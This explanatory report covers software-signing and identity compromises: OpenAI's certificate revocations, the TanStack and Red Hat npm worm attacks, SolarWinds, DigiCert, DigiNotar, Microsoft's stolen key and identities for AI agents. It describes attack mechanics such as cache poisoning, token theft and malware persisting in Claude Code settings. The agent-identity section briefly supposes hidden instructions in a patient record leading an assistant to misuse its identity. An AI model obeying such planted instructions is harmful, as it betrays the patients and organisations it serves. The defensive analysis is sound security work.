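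The table below shows the number of days in each case. The count for the May exposure starts from the TanStack compromise. Lovejoy's *PSA* quotes OpenAI as dating that compromise to May 11.

| | Axios incident | TanStack incident |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | March 31 | May 11 |
| OpenAI's announcement | April 10 | May 13 |
| Revocation date set by OpenAI | May 8 | June 12 |
| Days from exposure to revocation | 38 | 32 |
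| Days from announcement to revocation | 28 | 30 |

OpenAI called the first period a 30-day window, but users had 28 days from the day of the announcement. A thief who had copied the key on March 31 would have had 38 days.

### What the notarization records could establish

OpenAI doesn't say which day the block on new notarizations began. If it began close to the April announcement, a thief would have had up to ten days to obtain a ticket. Apple's scan might not have stopped them. 9to5Mac describes a version of the MacSync Stealer malware that had both a valid developer signature and Apple's notarization.

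Apple keeps a record of the software notarized under each developer's signing key. OpenAI reviewed the entries for its old certificate and found nothing unexpected. This is good evidence that nobody had obtained a notarization ticket for malware signed with that key. If the review had found an unknown app, Apple could have revoked that app's ticket without affecting any others.

The review is much weaker evidence that the key was safe. A thief can sign a file on their own computer, and Apple finds out only if somebody submits it for notarization. The records would not show malware that the thief was saving for later or had sent to a few victims with instructions for getting past the warning. OpenAI therefore claimed too much in its May statement when it said the review confirmed that no unexpected signing had occurred. Notarization records also can't reveal misuse of the Windows and Android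 keys.

OpenAI separately confirmed that its published apps had no unauthorised changes. That check would detect tampering with its own releases but not a fake app on someone else's website. The company also reported finding no malware signed with its certificates, but such malware could have gone unnoticed or unreported.

### Who remained exposed

Until revocation, the Mac users most at risk were those a scammer could persuade to override Gatekeeper. Scammers used to talk people through this, according to Six Colors. When Apple made the override more difficult, most switched to asking victims to paste commands into the Mac's Terminal program. OpenAI's name on the signature could have made such instructions more convincing.

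The notarization requirement did not protect Macs running macOS versions earlier than 10.14.5. OpenAI's own apps may not run on systems that old, but a fake version could. Revocation also would not immediately reach an offline Mac because, according to Apple, Gatekeeper checks for it online.

It is harder to judge how well Windows users were protected after the May incident. OpenAI told them they didn't need to do anything, and said it was re-signing all its apps. But its statement describes no second check for Windows comparable to notarization, and gives a revocation date only for the Mac certificate. Users of iPhone apps were better protected, because Apple signs App Store apps itself, and a fake signed with OpenAI's developer key would still have had to pass Apple's review.

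### Honest apps in the Trash

OpenAI had warned that old versions might stop working after May 8. Its explanation of the delay mentioned only new downloads and first-time launches, but heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that macOS on some Macs flagged installed copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas as malware and moved them to the Trash, sometimes right after a restart. The site's editors saw this happen with Atlas. Up-to-date copies continued to work, but not everyone had seen OpenAI's requests to update.

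Macs displayed a warning that ChatGPT "was not opened because it contains malware", according to OS X Daily's *Mac Saying ChatGPT is Malware?* (2026). The warning was false, as the only problem with the blocked copies was their revoked certificate. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one user wondered whether Apple and OpenAI were feuding, and a member of Apple's support staff replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios.

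False warnings can also lead people to ignore real ones. Matiello11 (2026), in *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, reported that macOS had blocked even a fresh installer from OpenAI's website, though this single account doesn't establish which version the site supplied. Another user suggested looking for the "Open Anyway" option, but only if the installer was certainly genuine, because a thief would need a victim to use the same override.

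OpenAI's version lists added to the confusion. In April, the company listed the earliest versions signed with the new certificate, so users with those versions were safe. In May, it listed the last versions signed with the old certificate, so users with those versions still had to update.

### Customers' allowlists

Some businesses allow only approved software to run on their Macs. Their allowlists may identify OpenAI by its Team ID, a code that Apple assigns to the developer, or by the fingerprint (a hash) of its certificate. OpenAI says on its help page that the Team ID has not changed, so rules based on it may not need editing. But businesses that used fingerprints had to replace them after each rotation and accept both the old and new certificates while their employees were updating.

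OpenAI's old and new certificates share the same Team ID, so a rule based on that ID would accept malware signed with a stolen OpenAI key. Listing certificate fingerprints instead takes more work, but it would let a business update its own Macs first and then block anything signed with the old certificate, without waiting for Apple to revoke it.

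## The TanStack packages that were malicious and correctly attested

The malware that reached two OpenAI employees' computers in May 2026 came in packages with valid signatures and build provenance. The packages belonged to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. One of the affected packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). On May 11, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions on npm, two for each of 42 TanStack packages. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the public security advisory, confirms that they used TanStack's genuine publishing identity. They had not stolen a password or an npm token from any maintainer.

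### How a stranger's code reached the release job

traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that TanStack maintainer Tanner Linsley published the same day. He describes three weaknesses that the attackers needed in combination. Each was an assumption that one part of the system made about another.

TanStack keeps its source code on GitHub, where anyone can copy a repository, change the copy and propose the change to the owners (a pull request). One of TanStack's automated GitHub jobs measured how each proposed change would affect the size of its packages, which required building and running the proposed code. GitHub normally holds such jobs until a maintainer approves a first-time contributor, but this one used a setting that skips the approval and runs the job as if it came from the main repository. The job's author had recognised the danger and given the job read-only permissions, assuming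 that a stranger's code could then do no harm.

But those permissions didn't cover the cache, where GitHub stores downloaded components so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. TanStack's release job used the same cache without checking that its contents were safe. At 11:29, the attackers' code saved a poisoned entry of 1.1 gigabytes where the release job would look. Two minutes later, the attackers removed the changes from the pull request and closed it. The poisoned entry stayed in the cache for nearly eight hours, until a maintainer merged somebody else's legitimate change and the release job loaded it.

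The release job could publish to npm through trusted publishing. GitHub gives the job a short-lived token that identifies it, and npm accepts packages from whoever presents that token. The project doesn't have to guard a permanent password, but this is safe only if nothing except the publishing step uses the token, and any program running inside the job could get it. The attackers' code took the token from the machine's memory and sent its packages straight to npm. The token's short life didn't prevent this, because the code was already running in the job when GitHub issued the token.

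The malware had broken the project's tests, so the release job skipped TanStack's own publishing step and failed. A second release run, started by another legitimate change, did the same. Linsley considers the failed tests lucky, because malware that passed them might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The attackers used known methods. A researcher had described the cache attack in 2024, and the code that stole the token came from a March 2025 attack on another project and still contained a comment crediting its source.

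### What the provenance recorded

Anyone who checked the malicious packages would have found the following entries, which SLSA lists in its own analysis of the attack.

| Entry | Value | Why it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | Both release runs took place on GitHub's machines |
| Repository | TanStack's router repository | The release job belonged to it |
| Workflow | TanStack's release workflow | The attackers had not altered it |
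| Branch | The main branch | Maintainers had merged legitimate changes into it, which started both runs |

The signature was also genuine. Sigstore, which npm uses for provenance, issues a certificate to anyone with a valid token from the job, and the attackers' code had one.

A relying party would naturally but wrongly conclude from these entries that the source code on the main branch had produced the package. Each package contained a 2.3-megabyte malicious program that was neither on that branch nor in the package's own list of its contents. The provenance correctly identified the job that published the package, but it did not list the stranger's code that had come in through the cache.

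### The claim that the packages met Level 3

StepSecurity, which analysed the attack early on, said the packages carried valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Snyk repeated the claim and called the worm the first on npm to produce packages with such provenance. If they were right, the malicious packages met the highest build level in the specification.

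SLSA disagrees. It says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that the TanStack attack broke three of the isolation rules that a Level 3 platform must enforce:

- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The attackers' job did exactly that.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key or identity that signs the provenance. The release job's token was within reach of everything it ran.
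- A build must not be able to influence the environment of a later one. The attackers' files waited in the cache for the next release.

SLSA has an interest in finding that its top grade didn't fail, but Linsley's account supports that finding. A poisoned cache entry passed from one job to another, and a platform that allows this doesn't meet the published requirements. StepSecurity makes the more general point, which is true at either level, that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended.

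The mistake is easy to make because a SLSA level describes the build platform, and a valid signature on the provenance doesn't establish that level. The relying party has to find out separately what the named platform guarantees. According to SLSA, the relying party at Level 2 trusts every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 it trusts the platform to isolate those developers from one another. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that somebody else maintains, so whoever controls that workflow becomes a new target.

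### The spread to AI packages

The malware was a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm collected passwords, tokens and keys from the computer, looked up which other packages the developer maintained, and published infected versions of those. Earlier versions of the worm had been spreading through npm since September 2025. TeamPCP, a criminal group that researchers also connect to the hijacked releases of the AI library LiteLLM, claimed responsibility for the May attack.

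The victims included Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. The Hacker News reports that Mistral confirmed that infected versions of its software kits were released on npm and PyPI. Customers use these kits to call Mistral's models from their own programs. The company said that the attack had affected one developer's device and that it had no evidence of a breach of its infrastructure. TeamPCP nevertheless offered to sell about 5 gigabytes of what it described as Mistral's internal source code for $25,000. The worm also reached the PyPI package of Guardrails AI, whose software checks the inputs and outputs of language models.

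Counts of the affected packages vary by source and date. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions across both registries as of May 12, based on figures from the security companies Aikido and Snyk. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* reports more than 160 packages, and SLSA reports more than 170. Snyk's article gives 169 in one place and, in another, more than 200 in addition to TanStack's own. For the automation company UiPath alone, Snyk counts over 40 packages and NewMaxx counts 65. The sources agree only on the figure for TanStack itself, which is 84 versions.

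Removing an infected package did not remove the worm, which had copied itself into the settings of the code editor VS Code and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it would run again when the developer next used either of them. On some computers it also installed a program that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files if it didn't. Snyk therefore told victims to disable that program before revoking any credentials, although responders usually revoke credentials first.

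The attackers also used signatures to protect their own update channel. If the Python version of the malware lost contact with its server, it searched public messages on GitHub for a new address and accepted an address only if its signature matched a public key built into the malware. Defenders could read the messages, but without TeamPCP's signing key they could not redirect the malware to their own server.

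### Red Hat's packages

Three weeks later, provenance did contain evidence of an attack, but npm and its users didn't act on it. On June 1, attackers published malicious versions of packages that the software company Red Hat uses to build its cloud console. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) counts 96 versions of 32 packages, all with valid provenance. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) puts the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week.

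The attackers controlled a Red Hat developer's GitHub account. Red Hat required a review for changes to the main branch, so they created temporary branches, some lasting only about a second, and put their own publishing job on each. The job had the same file name as the real release workflow. npm checked the repository and the file name but not the branch or the file's contents, so it accepted the packages.

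SafeDep compared the provenance of a clean version of one package with that of the malicious version that followed it. Both listed the same repository and workflow file, but the clean version came from the main branch and the malicious one from a branch that had a random-looking name and no longer existed. npm's command for checking signatures reported the malicious version as verified. The branch name is still in Sigstore's transparency log, so investigators could find it after npm deleted the packages.

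*Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Red Hat removed most of the infected packages within two hours of publication. But the attackers kept publishing, and when SafeDep looked, the newest version of every affected package was again malicious. Anyone who followed the standard advice to update would have installed the worm. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (BoostSecurity, 2026) traced activity from the stolen account over about nine and a half hours.

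BoostSecurity suspected from the start that the attack had begun on a developer's computer. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) later attributed it to a VS Code extension containing malware, which had compromised the account by May 29. Red Hat found no infected packages in its products and closed the incident on June 17. TeamPCP had made its worm freely available in May, so the attacker can't be identified from the code.

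### SolarWinds in 2020

The SolarWinds attack, the best-known case of a correctly signed malicious release, is older than any of these tools. Intruders in the company's build platform, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, altered Orion, a network management product. SolarWinds signed the altered version with its own key, as it did with every release, so the intruders didn't need to steal the key. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version.

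At both SolarWinds and TanStack, the source code was clean and the attackers tampered with the software between source and release. Build provenance would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a record from the company's build platform would have correctly listed the source and the platform. Level 3 would not have helped either, because the attackers had compromised the platform itself.

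The two cases differ most in how long they went undetected. An outside researcher publicly reported the TanStack packages at about 19:50, half an hour after the first appeared. The altered Orion updates started going out in March 2020, and the security company FireEye found the backdoor that December after discovering that it was a victim. The Orion updates worked normally and drew little attention, while TanStack's malware failed the project's tests and began stealing as soon as anyone installed it.

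### Did provenance give false assurance?

Endor Labs points out that TanStack appeared to have done everything right. All its maintainers used two-factor login, and the project had replaced permanent tokens with trusted publishing and signed provenance for every release. BoostSecurity compares provenance to the padlock in a web browser, which people took to mean that a site was safe when it meant only that the connection was encrypted. BoostSecurity sees the defaults as the deeper problem, because a project can restrict publishing to a protected branch only if it knows about the option and turns it on, and most never do.

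SLSA replies that provenance is evidence, and that someone still has to decide whether it is good enough. It also argues that Level 2 has value, because an impostor who can't run a project's build jobs can't produce provenance that names the project's repository.

Both sides can be right, depending on who is attacking. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new releases are malicious. Impostors published nine of them, and attackers inside the project's own pipeline published the other. A relying party that requires provenance from the right repository rejects the nine, and the malicious share of what it accepts falls from 1% to about 0.1% (1 in 991). If all the attackers learn to work from inside the pipeline, all 10 releases pass and the share returns to 1%. The worm makes this shift easier, because each infected developer may have access to another project's pipeline.

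SLSA's reply defends the specification better than it defends how people use it. It admits that no policy applied to TanStack's provenance could have protected anyone relying on it, because the entries were exactly the ones a policy would expect. The Red Hat packages are a better example of evidence that a careful reader could have used, but npm didn't check the branch and its verification command gave no warning. Two security companies got the level of TanStack's provenance wrong, so it is hard to expect ordinary developers to judge how far to trust a "verified" label.

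### Remedies

The remedies work against different attacks. The table gives the likely effect of each on the three cases.

| Remedy | TanStack | Red Hat | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated builds | Keeps the poisoned cache out | No effect, since the attackers wrote the build job | No effect, since intruders controlled the platform |
| Comparison with an independent rebuild | Reveals a mismatch | Reveals a mismatch if the rebuilder uses the main branch | Reveals a mismatch, but outsiders don't have the source |
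| One-day wait before installing | Probably blocks it | Probably blocks it | No effect, since detection took months |
| Check on the expected branch | Passes | Blocks it | No record to check |

The isolated builds that SLSA Level 3 requires address the cause of the TanStack attack most directly. They don't fix the job that ran a stranger's code. SLSA treats that problem as outside its scope, and attackers could exploit it in other ways, such as by stealing publishing credentials.

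An independent rebuilder would not have had TanStack's poisoned cache, so its file would have lacked the malware. But comparing rebuilds works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and instructions always give an identical file. Many builds are not, because details such as the build time end up in the file. Customers could still install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original, though they would then have to trust the rebuilder. Rebuilding also can't expose a malicious component that the source code lists as a dependency, because both builds would include it.

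A waiting period is the easiest remedy to adopt, and these cases suggest it would have protected the most people. OSV published its advisory less than five hours after the last malicious TanStack version appeared. Waiting half a day would have been safer, because TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove nearly all the infected versions. npm doesn't let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on.

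Security companies scan new packages automatically, so malware can be detected even if everybody waits and nobody is infected early. According to Snyk, automated analysis flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication. Snyk sells such analysis, but the speed of the public report makes the claim plausible. Attackers can respond by writing malware that stays dormant until the waiting period is over. The backdoor in Orion shows that a patient attacker would do this.

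Checks on the expected source and process take little effort, but somebody has to choose the right checks. Snyk recommends tying publishing rights to a particular workflow and branch. That would have stopped the Red Hat attack but not the TanStack one, where the packages came from the real workflow on the real branch. BoostSecurity adds that npm has no setting for the branch, so a project has to enforce it through a separate GitHub feature. The useful warning sign for TanStack was that packages had been published from workflow runs that failed. SLSA says that standard tools don't look for this, and that an alert would have caught it within minutes.

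The latest version of SLSA can also record how a change got into the source code, including whether anyone reviewed it. A policy that required a review would have rejected Red Hat's temporary branches. Few organisations can check all these records for every component they use, so SLSA proposes that a trusted verifier check them and publish a single signed verdict. Attackers would then have reason to steal the verifier's signing key as well.

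npm now offers an option called staged publishing, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity thinks that this would have stopped the Red Hat attack outright. It would probably have stopped the TanStack attack too, since the maintainers would have had to approve 84 releases that they had not made. It would not have helped SolarWinds, whose staff had every reason to approve the altered Orion releases as their own.

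TanStack removed the setting that had let strangers' code run without approval and added automated scans of its build jobs. It also considered restricting pull requests from outsiders, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks* (2026). That would block some attackers, but an open-source project gets much of its help through such requests. The legitimate change that triggered the first malicious release had also come in as a pull request.

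## Compromised issuers of identity at DigiCert, DigiNotar and Microsoft

An attacker who gets into an organisation that issues identities can obtain new, valid ones in many companies' names, whereas a stolen signing key lets a thief impersonate only the company it belongs to. This can happen even if the impersonated companies guarded their own keys perfectly. They have no stolen file or strange login to investigate, and they can't request the revocation of a certificate they don't know exists.

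### Certificates collected by the wrong people

DigiCert, a large American certificate authority, sells extended validation (EV) certificates for code signing. For these, it checks the customer's identity more strictly and requires the signing key to stay in a hardware device. After DigiCert approves an order, the customer enters an initialisation code into an installation program, which sets up the device and fetches the certificate.

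On April 2, 2026, an attacker posing as a customer sent DigiCert's support chat a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. Security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer, according to Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident*. DigiCert contained that computer the next day and believed the incident was over. On April 4, the attacker used the same method to infect a second analyst's computer, which had no monitoring software. DigiCert didn't find that infection until April 14. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* describes the delay as almost two weeks, though it was ten days by these dates.

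DigiCert's support analysts could view a customer's account as the customer saw it. They couldn't place orders in this view, but they could see the initialisation codes for approved certificates that customers hadn't yet collected. Anyone with such a code could collect the certificate. The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) quotes DigiCert's admission that its threat model did not include an attacker viewing the codes through a compromised analyst account.

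DigiCert's identity checks had worked, since the companies were real and had ordered the certificates. The attacker collected the certificates first, on different hardware. As Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* points out, this didn't require access to any key the companies already had. DigiCert also tied support staff's logins to their computers, which stops someone who steals a password but not someone operating a staff member's computer.

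DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. It tied 27 to the attacker, 11 through reports from outsiders and 16 through its own investigation. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. heise online's *After malware attack* counts 61 certificates in DigiCert's published list, belonging to organisations in 13 countries. The organisations include the computer maker Lenovo, the Chinese technology company Tencent and the German security company DigiFors.

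*DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the outside reports began arriving on April 5, but DigiCert at first handled them as routine complaints about misused certificates. Its security team reopened the investigation only when a pattern emerged. DigiCert acknowledged that it was lucky to have received this outside help. The security company Expel, which says it reported the misuse, later attributed the attack to part of GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese cybercrime group.

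The attackers used the certificates to sign malware called Zhong Stealer. Airlock Digital searched VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and found 39 files signed with certificates on DigiCert's list. It describes ten of them. At least 33 antivirus products flagged each of nine of these, but none flagged the tenth, which was signed in Tencent's name. That file could be malware that no product recognised, or a legitimate program whose certificate DigiCert had revoked as a precaution.

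DigiCert backdated each revocation to the day it had issued the certificate. Windows can keep accepting a time-stamped signature that predates the revocation, so a later date might have left some of the malware with valid signatures. Backdating did little harm to the customers whose 27 certificates were stolen, since they had never received those certificates. Some of the other 33 customers may already have signed software, and NewMaxx warns that those programs might fail signature checks. OpenAI had many more working apps to consider when it delayed revoking its own certificate.

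### Deceiving an issuer without breaking in

Criminals can also get certificates by applying for them under false names. In May 2026, Microsoft shut down a criminal service it calls Fox Tempest, which had obtained more than 1,000 certificates from Microsoft's own signing service. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service*, the group allegedly used identities stolen from people in the United States and Canada. Its customers signed fake installers for programs such as Microsoft Teams, some of which led to ransomware.

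Each Fox Tempest certificate was valid for only 72 hours. Short lifetimes make a stolen certificate less useful, but they do little against a criminal who can keep applying for new ones. DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* explains that the industry cut the maximum lifetime of code signing certificates from 39 months to 459 days in early 2026.

A second breach at DigiCert may make such applications easier. Intruders gained access to a database containing customers' passports, driving licences and utility bills, according to Greig (2026), in *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info*. The access began in June 2026, but DigiCert didn't confirm it until October. The company says that the intruders couldn't issue certificates and that it knows of no misuse of the documents. But an impostor would need this kind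 of evidence to pass another authority's identity checks.

### Microsoft Defender's false alarm

On April 30, Microsoft responded to the stolen DigiCert certificates by updating Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, with a rule meant to catch malicious certificates. The rule was too broad, and Defender flagged genuine DigiCert root certificates as malware. Some organisations took the alerts for real infections and rebuilt their systems, according to *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026).

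On some computers, Defender removed two of the roots from Windows' list of trusted authorities. heise online reports that those computers could no longer make secure connections to websites with DigiCert certificates. heise online doubted that the faulty update was linked to the theft, because it came almost two weeks after the last revocation. Microsoft later confirmed that it had written the rule in response to the theft.

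The attackers had 27 certificates at the bottom of DigiCert's chains. Blocking those by their fingerprints would have left DigiCert's other certificates working, whereas removing a root disables every certificate below it, including those of unrelated websites. The error also showed that Defender can edit the list of trusted roots, so whoever controls its updates can change which authorities a computer trusts, a dependency that few Windows users would have considered.

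Microsoft corrected the rule within days. DigiCert told customers in *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) that its roots were sound and that Windows should restore them automatically after the next Defender update. Administrators could compare the restored roots with a copy saved before April 30, if their organisation had kept one.

### DigiNotar's missing records

The DigiCert thieves left entries in the company's records, so DigiCert could work out which certificates to revoke. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, could not do this after an intruder took control of its certificate-issuing servers in 2011. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware devices that prevent copying, but the intruder could use the servers to request signatures from those devices.

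Google was not a DigiNotar customer. That didn't matter, because browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on their list. Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance of at least one break-in is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

A website owner who picks the safest certificate authority still faces nearly all of that risk, because an intruder at any of the other 99 can issue a certificate in the site's name.

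On July 10, the intruder issued a certificate that covered Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed this one and made no public announcement. On August 28, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why the Chrome browser was showing a certificate warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Most other browsers would have shown no warning. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29, 50 days after the intruder issued it.

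In its investigation, the Dutch security company Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses from which browsers had checked with DigiNotar's servers whether the Google certificate was still valid. More than 99% of the addresses were in Iran. Whoever used the certificate could probably have read the email of people at those addresses.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others. DigiNotar had stored its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder could alter them, and Fox-IT found serial numbers that matched no certificate it knew of. Ordinary revocation can't block unknown certificates, because an authority has to know about a certificate to put it on the revocation list. DigiNotar's servers had been answering "good" for any serial number that wasn't on the list. After the break-in, the company changed them to reject any serial number missing from its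 records of genuine certificates. This protected only users whose browsers checked with those servers and refused to continue without an answer.

Browser makers therefore stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also cut off its honest customers, including the Dutch government. The government used DigiNotar certificates for services that included its national login system, and at first it hoped to keep those issued under its own root. On September 3 it gave up on them and took over the company's operations. The interior minister warned that people could no longer be sure a government website was genuine. Connections between government computers could also fail if one side rejected the other's certificate. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the update removing DigiNotar by about a week for Dutch users, which gave agencies time to replace their certificates but left those users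 exposed to false ones for longer. DigiNotar went bankrupt the same month.

### Certificate transparency

Google engineers responded with certificate transparency, which records website certificates in transparency logs that the authorities don't control. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to several logs. Each log operator returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome and Safari have required them for new certificates since 2018, and Firefox since 2025.

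An intruder at a certificate authority can still issue a false certificate, but these browsers will reject it unless log operators have promised to publish it. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates issued in its name. If Google had been able to do this in 2011, it might have found the false certificate issued on July 10 within a day or two.

A log's operator arranges the hashes of the entries in a tree, so proving that one certificate is among $n$ entries takes only about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For a billion certificates, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or less than a kilobyte. A dishonest operator could sign a promise to publish an entry and never publish it, so browsers require promises from more than one log.

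No public log covers signed software as broadly as Certificate Transparency logs cover website certificates, largely because computers use the two kinds of certificate differently.

| | Website certificates | Code-signing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks them | Mainly a few browsers | Operating systems, antivirus programs, installers and company allowlists |
| When they check | While the computer is online | Often offline, sometimes years after signing |
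| Name in the certificate | A unique web address | A company name, which other companies may share |
| What one false certificate allows | Impersonation of the listed sites | Signatures on any number of files |

Browser makers could require certificate logging because the owner of a site that stopped loading would quickly get a logged certificate. If Microsoft required log entries for all Windows software, it would block old programs whose makers may no longer exist. It could apply the rule only to new certificates, but a log of certificates still wouldn't show what their holders had signed. Sigstore's logs record individual signatures, but only for projects that use Sigstore. Apple does not publish its notarization records.

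A public log might not have exposed the DigiCert theft quickly either. Each victim had ordered a certificate and would have expected to see one in its name. Only a company that remembered it hadn't collected its certificate yet would have noticed a problem. DigiCert could have given the same warning by emailing the customer when someone collected the certificate. The log would have been more useful later, when researchers who had found a few stolen certificates could have searched it for others.

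### Microsoft's stolen sign-in key

In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. A token is a short signed statement that the holder has logged in to a particular account. An email service that receives one checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. With the key, the attackers could use their own computers to make tokens for other people's accounts, so Microsoft's login system had no record of those tokens.

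The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intruders accessed mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board describes it as affiliated with the Chinese government.

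Several errors by Microsoft gave one old key this reach. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer email accounts and intended to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after this caused a major outage in 2021. It had no alert for keys that were too old. The key still should not have worked on government mailboxes, which relied on a separate set of keys. But Microsoft had begun publishing both sets in one place without properly updating the software that told them apart. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The Board concluded that the key and this flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

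The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, a month after the first known access. It had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which used a log of access to individual emails. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the new activity could have passed for normal use, but the department investigated. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs to everyone at no extra charge. Microsoft could not be sure from its own records when the intrusion began, because it normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days.

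Microsoft invalidated the key in late June. The group almost immediately began phishing for access to the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that its forged tokens had stopped working.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it said the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key and soon realised the statement was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

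The group had also broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the computer of an engineer from a company that Microsoft had bought. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are connected but has produced no specific evidence. This uncertainty complicates recovery. Invalidating a stolen key stops attackers from using it, but if investigators don't know how the thief reached that key, they can't tell which other keys the thief took. The Board considered that question unresolved too.

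### Identities for AI agents

Programs, including AI agents, increasingly have their own identities. If the hospital's assistant asks a laboratory's system for a patient's blood test, the laboratory needs to know which program is asking and on whose behalf. Many companies still give such programs a password that never expires, so a thief who steals it can use it until somebody changes it.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, uses short-lived certificates and tokens. In a typical installation, an issuing server first verifies the machine. A helper program on that machine then checks the program requesting an identity, for example by its system account or the software package it runs from. If these match an approved description, the server issues an identity that often lasts about an hour. A working group at the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, is extending this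 approach to programs that call one another across different systems. In February 2026, NIST proposed a project on how existing identity standards could be applied to AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

These systems can fail as DigiCert's did, because an issuer can approve the right program and still give its identity to an intruder. Malicious code running inside the assistant may match the approved description, just as the attackers' code at TanStack obtained the release job's token. An issuer can make theft harder by tying an identity to one machine. Unmitigated Risk lists an IETF draft that would let a certificate authority check a device's identity through hardware attestation. If DigiCert had linked each order to the customer's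 own device this way, the stolen codes would not have worked on the attackers' hardware. But this wouldn't stop an intruder already on the right machine, or prevent hidden instructions in a patient's record from causing the assistant to misuse its genuine identity.

Incomplete records like DigiNotar's could be a more severe problem with agents because there are so many identities to track. If a company runs 5,000 agents and each renews its identity every hour, the issuer creates 120,000 identities a day. An intruder who controls the issuer could hide a few extra ones among them. The company could copy each record to a log on separate systems and automatically compare the log with the agents it meant to start. It would probably keep the log private, since the names in it could reveal how its systems work.

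Short-lived identities would make it easier to distrust an issuer than it was for the Dutch government. Once the company had installed a new root, its agents could get new identities within minutes, and the old ones would expire within the hour anyway. But if the issuer is offline for longer than an hour, every agent that depends on it stops. A second issuer, set up in advance, would keep them running but give attackers another system to target.

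Microsoft's mistake is easy to repeat when agents work across organisations. If the laboratory accepts agents from ten hospitals, it holds public keys from ten issuers, and each issuer should be able to vouch only for its own hospital's agents. SPIFFE includes the issuing organisation in each agent's name and requires the recipient to check the signature against only that organisation's keys. If the laboratory's programmers put all the keys on one list and accept any match, a thief with one hospital's private key can impersonate agents from all ten.

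Even a correct identity may not show who authorised a request. An internet standard for exchanging login tokens lets a token name both the user and the program acting for them, so the laboratory could record that the assistant made the request on behalf of a particular doctor. This works best when the organisations have agreed on rules in advance. Reid and colleagues contrast this with open environments, where agents deal with strangers and no central authority governs them. In an open environment, the laboratory might verify an unknown agent's signature and still have no reason to trust the organisation that issued its identity.

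## The hijacked LiteLLM releases and the design of secure updates

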